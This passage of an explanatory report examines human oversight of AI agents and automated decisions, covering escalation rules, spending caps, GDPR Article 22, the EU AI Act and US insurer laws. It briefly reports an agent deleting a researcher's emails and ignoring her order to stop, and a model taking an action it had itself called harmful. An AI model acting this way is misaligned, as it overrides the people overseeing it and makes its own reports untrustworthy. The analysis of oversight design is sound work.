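Letting a model choose what to escalate protected people almost as well as asking about every action. But the model in this experiment escalated all seven unrequested actions, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model overlooks some.

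The advance rules covered spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When later asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. The few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to notice them.

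Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group only, so the comparison was not fully random. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. The experiment still suggests that asking people to write their own rules does little unless they are willing to forbid some actions.

### Current practice in finance departments

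Finance departments mostly keep people involved. According to survey figures from the market research firm IDC, reported by the Cyprus Mail, 24% of organisations already have AI agents working in finance, and finance respondents have introduced agents into 56% of their processes. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the second includes trials or covers only firms that already use agents.

Depending on the task, 70% to 74% of respondents either review only exceptions or keep a person involved in most decisions. These figures combine two quite different arrangements, so they don't show how common exception review is on its own.

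IDC warns that human checks can fail in two ways. One is cognitive overload, when staff get more information than they can handle and miss warnings. The other is vigilance atrophy, when a system works well for so long that staff stop looking closely. Reducing the number of alerts eases overload but can worsen vigilance atrophy by giving bored reviewers even less to do. A company could address both problems by sending staff fewer requests and occasionally including a test case with a known error.

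IDC also recommends grouping related alerts and showing the original document next to the agent's output. In the invoice example, the supplier's email would appear beside the proposed change of bank details. IDC expects companies to move from checking each transaction to designing and monitoring the process, but the survey doesn't show that they would make fewer mistakes by doing so.

Cost and staffing push companies in the same direction. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by a technology executive, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent. IDC (2026) adds that finance, law and several other fields have too few qualified people to provide this oversight.

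Reviewers also need the authority to object. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says companies should name the person responsible for a decision and let them stop the system without penalty. A clerk whose manager complains about every late payment will be reluctant to hold a payment back.

### Limits that work when nobody is watching

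A company can also limit what the agent can do. In the escalation rule, these limits mostly lower *L*, the loss when something goes wrong, while a more attentive reviewer lowers *h*, the chance that the reviewer errs.

A spending cap is the simplest safeguard. If the company's genuine payments rarely exceed £50,000 a day, it can have its bank refuse any payment that would take the daily total above £60,000. Someone who checks the account each morning will then find at most a day's losses. The cap doesn't make any individual payment more likely to be correct, and if it is too low, it will hold up genuine payments.

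Restricting an agent's access can prevent it from taking certain actions. The agent could be able to read supplier records but not change bank details, which only a member of staff with a separate login could do. The fraudster might still fool that staff member, who would, however, see only a few such requests a month instead of 300 requests of all kinds every working day.

The company can make other actions reversible. The agent could archive records instead of deleting them, and prepare payments as drafts. A completed bank transfer is much harder to reverse, so a delay before execution is more useful there. If the agent schedules payments in the morning and the bank sends them at five o'clock, a supervisor has several hours to cancel one. A supplier's new bank details could take effect after three working days, with a notice sent to the supplier's old address. Someone still has to check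 during the delay, but they don't have to be watching when the agent acts.

These limits have to be outside the agent's control. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A mail system that gave the agent no permission to delete would have prevented this.

The limits also shouldn't be easy for a busy user to remove. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In a finance department, someone other than the person waiting for the payments should control the cap.

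The company also needs a fallback for when nobody is available or someone stops the agent mid-task. When Claude Code runs without a user, it refuses actions that need approval unless someone has allowed them in advance or chosen a different mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. For the invoices, the agent should leave unapproved payments unpaid and keep a record of those it has already sent. Without that record, the person who takes over could send the same payment again.

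If the company wants to widen the agent's limits in stages, as Utah is doing with prescriptions, it should first run the agent on copies of past invoices that include known duplicates and frauds. Asking the agent what it would do is not an adequate test, because its answer may not match its actions. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found in October 2026 that one model took an action it had described as harmful when asked separately. The test should record which payments the agent tries to make, and include the staff who will review them, working at their normal pace.

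## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Many laws require a person to take part in decisions such as turning down a loan or refusing to pay for an operation, so banks and insurers have less freedom than the company with the invoice agent to choose how closely to supervise their systems. European laws mostly try to ensure that a person can step in. Several American states let an insurer's software approve treatment but require a doctor to make any refusal. Lawmakers adopted both kinds of rule with little evidence that the person would improve the decisions.

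### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This normally covers loan refusals but not film recommendations.

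GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* sets out three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. A lender that qualifies for the contract or consent exception can therefore refuse applicants automatically and involve staff only when someone complains, so these rights help only the applicants who use them.

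Organisations could also exploit the word "solely" by having a clerk click "confirm" on every decision. Regulators have tried to prevent this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and from the UK regulator that a "rubber-stamped" decision still falls under Article 22. The UK has since rewritten its version of the article around "meaningful human involvement", the phrase used in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*.

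Both sets of guidance treat it as a warning sign when a reviewer agrees with the software too often. As with coding agents, this sign can be misleading, because even a careful reviewer will rarely overrule accurate software. If a regulator demanded more overrides, that reviewer would make more mistakes.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

Companies could also avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use its scores when they decide on loans. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who was turned down for credit because of a score, then asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The bank could say that an employee had handled the application.

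The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first interpretation of Article 22 according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* explains that the court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. SCHUFA would owe the consumer no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank usually couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

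According to Michalsons, the court sent the case back to a German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, but its reasoning could also apply to a company that ranks job applicants for an employer or sells fraud scores to a benefits agency.

It is harder to tell when somebody draws "strongly" on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, the score changed few decisions. If they would have refused only 30, it changed most of them. The bank's records would be the same in both cases. The bank could test this by giving its officers copies of old files with the scores removed or altered. The ruling doesn't require such a test, but without one, neither the bank nor a regulator can know how much the officers contribute.

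### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. It applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit, health insurance pricing and the administration of justice. Under Article 14, a provider (usually the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do:

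- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control if they consider the second check disproportionate. The waiver can exempt some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm, such as getting the wrong person arrested.

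The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements cover most of what oversight needs, but they don't state how many errors an overseer should catch or how long a review should take. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define a clear standard for "effective" oversight. Article 14 has no validation standard for the reviewer, in the terms used for Utah's prescription pilots.

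### What applies in December 2026

Most of these oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July and left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
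|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies, with its original wording |
| AI Act: help staff understand the AI they use | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: recruitment, credit, justice and similar uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so they will not move back automatically if the standards are late again.

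Article 14 will not apply to a credit-scoring system that a bank starts using in November 2027 unless the system's design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a provider that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling that design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant redesigns, even those that would make oversight easier.

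The amendment also relaxed the training duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems will still apply from the later dates.

Article 22 may change too. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, had dropped the changes to the article's structure. The governments agreed a negotiating position on the wider package in October, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks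 cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

### Insurers' software may approve but not refuse

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, and may refuse if they judge that the treatment isn't medically necessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use software to approve these requests, but not to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. The software must also use information about the individual patient, not only data about a group.

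Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each refusal based on medical necessity, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas, Maryland and Nebraska passed related laws in 2025. Texas prohibits an automated system from making a refusal, even in part, while Nebraska only prohibits an algorithm from being the sole basis for one. Nebraska's wording leaves the same gap as Article 22, because an insurer can comply by adding a second, minor reason.

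An insurer loses money when it wrongly approves a treatment but saves money when it wrongly refuses one, even though the refusal may harm the patient. If it set its escalation threshold by its own losses, it would send too few refusals to a doctor. The law corrects this by requiring insurers to send every refusal to a doctor.

The state laws leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover nearly two-thirds of American workers who get insurance through their job. Private Medicare plans, whose members are mostly over 65, follow federal rules, which already require a doctor or similar professional to review any refusal made on medical grounds.

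### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

Many insurers had to involve doctors long before these laws mentioned software, with discouraging results. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system to check claims against a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. If a test or procedure was not on the list for the patient's diagnosis, the claim went to a company doctor, who could refuse a batch of claims without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

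At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Two minutes each would have taken 10,000 hours. Cigna replied that the system was simple matching software rather than AI, that it sped up payments, and that it dealt with claims for care patients had already received. These points about the software are reasonable, and reviewing a bill after treatment is less urgent than deciding whether treatment can start, but they do not explain what a doctor could contribute to a decision in 1.2 seconds.

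California's law would make it hard to defend a doctor who signs a decision without opening the patient's file, because that doctor has not considered the patient's history. To detect this, regulators would need records of when the doctor opened each file and what the doctor read, since a signature doesn't show how long the review took.

The dispute at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is about how freely staff could disagree with the software. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimates, and later within 1%. For a 20-day stay, 3% is about 14 hours, which leaves almost no room for judgement. UnitedHealth says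 the program is only a guide and that doctors decide what is covered.

Patients' families sued in November 2023. They claimed the program had a 90% error rate because about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed. That figure cannot be applied to refusals nobody appealed. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue one for breach of contract, because the insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The court had not yet ruled whether the allegations were true.

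Appeals can't make up for poor review because few patients use them. The health research organisation KFF found that private Medicare plans wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of these refusals, and the plans reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed, or roughly 306,000. Some reversals happened because a doctor sent in missing paperwork, so not every one was a mistake by the plan. Nobody appealed against the other 2.8 million refusals. If 15% of those were wrong, that would be about 420,000 errors, more than the appeals corrected. KFF also found that patients in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims.

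Traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance programme, seldom required prior approval before 2026. In January of that year it began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states, where private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Only a qualified clinician can refuse a request. But these clinicians work for the companies, and Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures of quality, so the companies gain from refusals.

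The share of requests the companies approve will be a poor measure of whether this works, because doctors may stop requesting treatments they expect the companies to refuse. Medicare could learn more by having independent doctors reassess a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and by following what happened to the patients. It should also count the days that patients wait, because a company that cannot refuse a request without a clinician can still leave it in a queue.

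### Green's case against requiring oversight

Green argues that these failures are part of a wider pattern. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised that people must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None precisely defined "meaningful".

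His first objection is that people cannot do what the policies expect. They struggle to judge whether a particular prediction is right, so they follow bad advice and reject good advice. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many matches credible as were correct. American judges often depart from risk scores, but this tends to make their decisions worse, as the bail studies also found. Explaining a prediction does not reliably help, and sometimes leads people to trust a wrong one.

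The job itself is also difficult, since judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. An agency typically buys software because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to check the predictions. Green borrows this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it one of the "ironies of automation".

Green's second objection is that requiring a human reviewer does harm even when the reviewer doesn't, because it makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the employee who operates it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the officers for not investigating properly. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Green thinks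 the chief and the companies were mainly responsible because they had put such a system into use.

Green finds the same flaw in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what the judge would have done anyway, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

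He would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would then publish its justification and use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

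Green's argument is persuasive where the reviewer has only the information the software had, because the reviewer then has little to add. In those cases, he is right that the agency should improve the system or drop it. The argument is weaker where the decisive fact is missing from the data. Green would change the algorithm to account for everything relevant, but nobody can list every relevant fact in advance. Excel Parking could have added a field for poor phone signal only after somebody had noticed the problem. Rules and discretion also don't have to conflict as sharply as he suggests, because an agency can follow the rule in ordinary cases and let a person depart from it when they can point to a specific new fact.

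Human review does work in some cases. Green mentions a study of a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. In the GEMINI breast screening study, senior readers found extra cancers by looking again at scans the software had flagged. But an agency can't assume that review will work, which is the more important half of Green's argument. His proposal would delay good systems as well as bad ones, and the existing process, in which officials decide unaided, would not have to pass any test. An agency should measure that process too, since the new arrangement only has to be better than the one it replaces.

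### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached similar conclusions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* describes twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken or too optimistic.

Two are about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three are about the people, who supposedly know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions. The other seven concern how people and systems work together:

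- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if somebody supervises it.
- The supervisor has the authority to disagree.
- The supervisor has suitable controls for overriding the system.
- People and machines together perform better.
- Explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight makes up for the system's faults.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, so a person formally made every decision. But advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The digital rights group Panoptykon found that advisers changed fewer than one classification in 100.

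Whether explanations help officials spot a system's mistakes matters for the law because legislators often treat transparency as the remedy. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for written cases. When the software's recommendation was wrong, a short, easily understood explanation made them choose less accurately. A plausible reason can make an error more convincing. Patients and applicants still need explanations for a separate purpose, which is to contest decisions.

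### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Researchers have repeatedly tested the assumption that people and machines work better together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

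People and automated systems together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that cared only about accuracy would on average have done better to use only the better one.

The average combines two opposite effects. Adding the AI improved results by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered results by 0.54 when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore bad advice, while people who are worse than the AI cannot. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, so a law that requires a person to approve every decision will reduce accuracy more often.

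Combinations of people and automated systems lost accuracy when people had to choose between options, such as when classifying an image. Decisions about loans, benefits and treatment are of this type. The combinations tended to gain when people created something, such as a piece of text, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the evidence for that gain is limited.

A later trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose, with or without help from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, but someone had already gathered and written up the facts of each case, which is much of a doctor's work in a clinic.

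Human review doesn't reliably remove unfairness. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system designed to reduce bias, and others used one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

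In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, a person received the AI's advice on every case and then made the final decision, so the results don't show that every division of work fails. The escalation rule instead sends a person only the cases in which they are likely to do better. Sweden's MASAI trial, where software decided which mammograms needed a second reader, came closer to that approach and found more cancers with less work. The results of the experiments mainly weaken the case for laws that put a person at the end of every decision to improve accuracy.

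### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors was never its only purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticises lawmakers for adding a person to make up for whatever the machine does badly, as though the strengths of each would simply combine. It calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The paper takes no side on whether people or algorithms should make decisions, but it advises lawmakers to first decide what the person is for. It distinguishes nine roles, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

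| Role | What the person is for | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation | Are decisions better than without the person? |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system in an emergency | Does the takeover work in a drill? |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | Can the person give reasons beyond the score? |
| Dignitary | Treating those affected with respect | Did anyone listen to them? |
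| Accountability | Answering for the result | Could the person have changed it? |
| Stand-in | Showing that a human was involved | Did the person do anything else? |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | Is there time to stop a harmful action? |
| "Warm body" | Preserving a human job | Does the job still exist? |
| Interface | Helping people to use or deal with the system | Can they get an answer? |

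The dignity argument is strongest when the state or a company does something serious to a person against their will. Someone facing jail or the loss of a benefit may reasonably want to put their case to somebody who can understand it, even if a formula would be right slightly more often. The argument is weaker when a person's request succeeds. Few patients would feel insulted if a computer approved their operation, which is another point in favour of approve-only authority.

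Reasons matter because they give people something to dispute. If a bank employee says "your income was too low", the applicant can show them a new payslip. The CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria by ruling that people can demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision. An employee who knows only the score cannot give that account. A human explanation may not be honest, because people can invent respectable reasons for a decision they made by habit.

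Green's criticism weakens the reply most on accountability. The Detroit officers were responsible for the arrest in that they could be disciplined for it, but this did not make the police chief answer for buying the system. Reviewers should answer for their own work, and the executive who chose the system and set their targets should answer for the rest.

A review like Cigna's serves none of these purposes. A doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds has not listened to the patient, cannot give a reason of their own and has exercised no judgement to be accountable for. When a real review serves dignity but makes decisions less accurate, lawmakers have to weigh dignity against accuracy, because less accurate decisions also harm people. Sometimes they can avoid that choice by dividing the work between the system and an official. The official could meet the applicant, explain the provisional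 result and collect new facts. They could change the result if those facts justified it, but not on a hunch alone.

### What a reviewer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the decision, the power to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds that organisations must give reviewers enough time and must not punish them for overriding the system. Most of these requirements can be checked without asking the organisation whether its oversight is "meaningful".

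Review time is the easiest to check. If an insurer refuses 10,000 requests a month and a proper review takes 10 minutes, it needs about 1,670 hours of doctors' time, or roughly 11 full-time doctors. Two doctors would have less than two minutes for each refusal, so a regulator can tell that something is wrong without reading any files. The time needed depends on the decision. Confirming that a form lacks a signature takes seconds, while deciding whether a frail patient can go home may take an hour.

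The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use, or they may repeat its mistake, as Michigan's staff did with averaged wages. A loan officer may need to phone the applicant, and an insurance doctor may need to speak to the doctor who requested the treatment. Green cites evidence that people use an algorithm better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This takes longer, which is one reason to do it for refusals rather than for every decision.

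A reviewer with real authority can change the result without first persuading a manager. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green thinks this requirement deserves further study, since it might prevent careless overrides. But a tired reviewer will agree with the system if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of explanation. An agency that wants reasons should ask for them whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees, at least for refusals and other decisions that harm the person affected.

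Penalties for disagreeing are often informal. The targets at naviHealth would discourage overrides even if every employee had the formal right to make them. Fear of blame can also discourage overrides, as it may have done with Kentucky's judges. An organisation could have an independent expert reassess a random sample of both accepted and overridden decisions, without knowing which were which. If it judged reviewers on the results, it could make wrongly accepting the software's output count as much as wrongly overruling it.

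The same sample would help to provide the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. An insurer could also slip in some files that the software wrongly recommends refusing and that independent doctors have already agreed should be approved, then count how many its own doctors approve. If they approve 45 of 50, the review is catching errors. If they approve only five, the doctors are mostly signing what the software gives them, and the insurer should learn this from its own checks rather than from a court case or a leaked spreadsheet.
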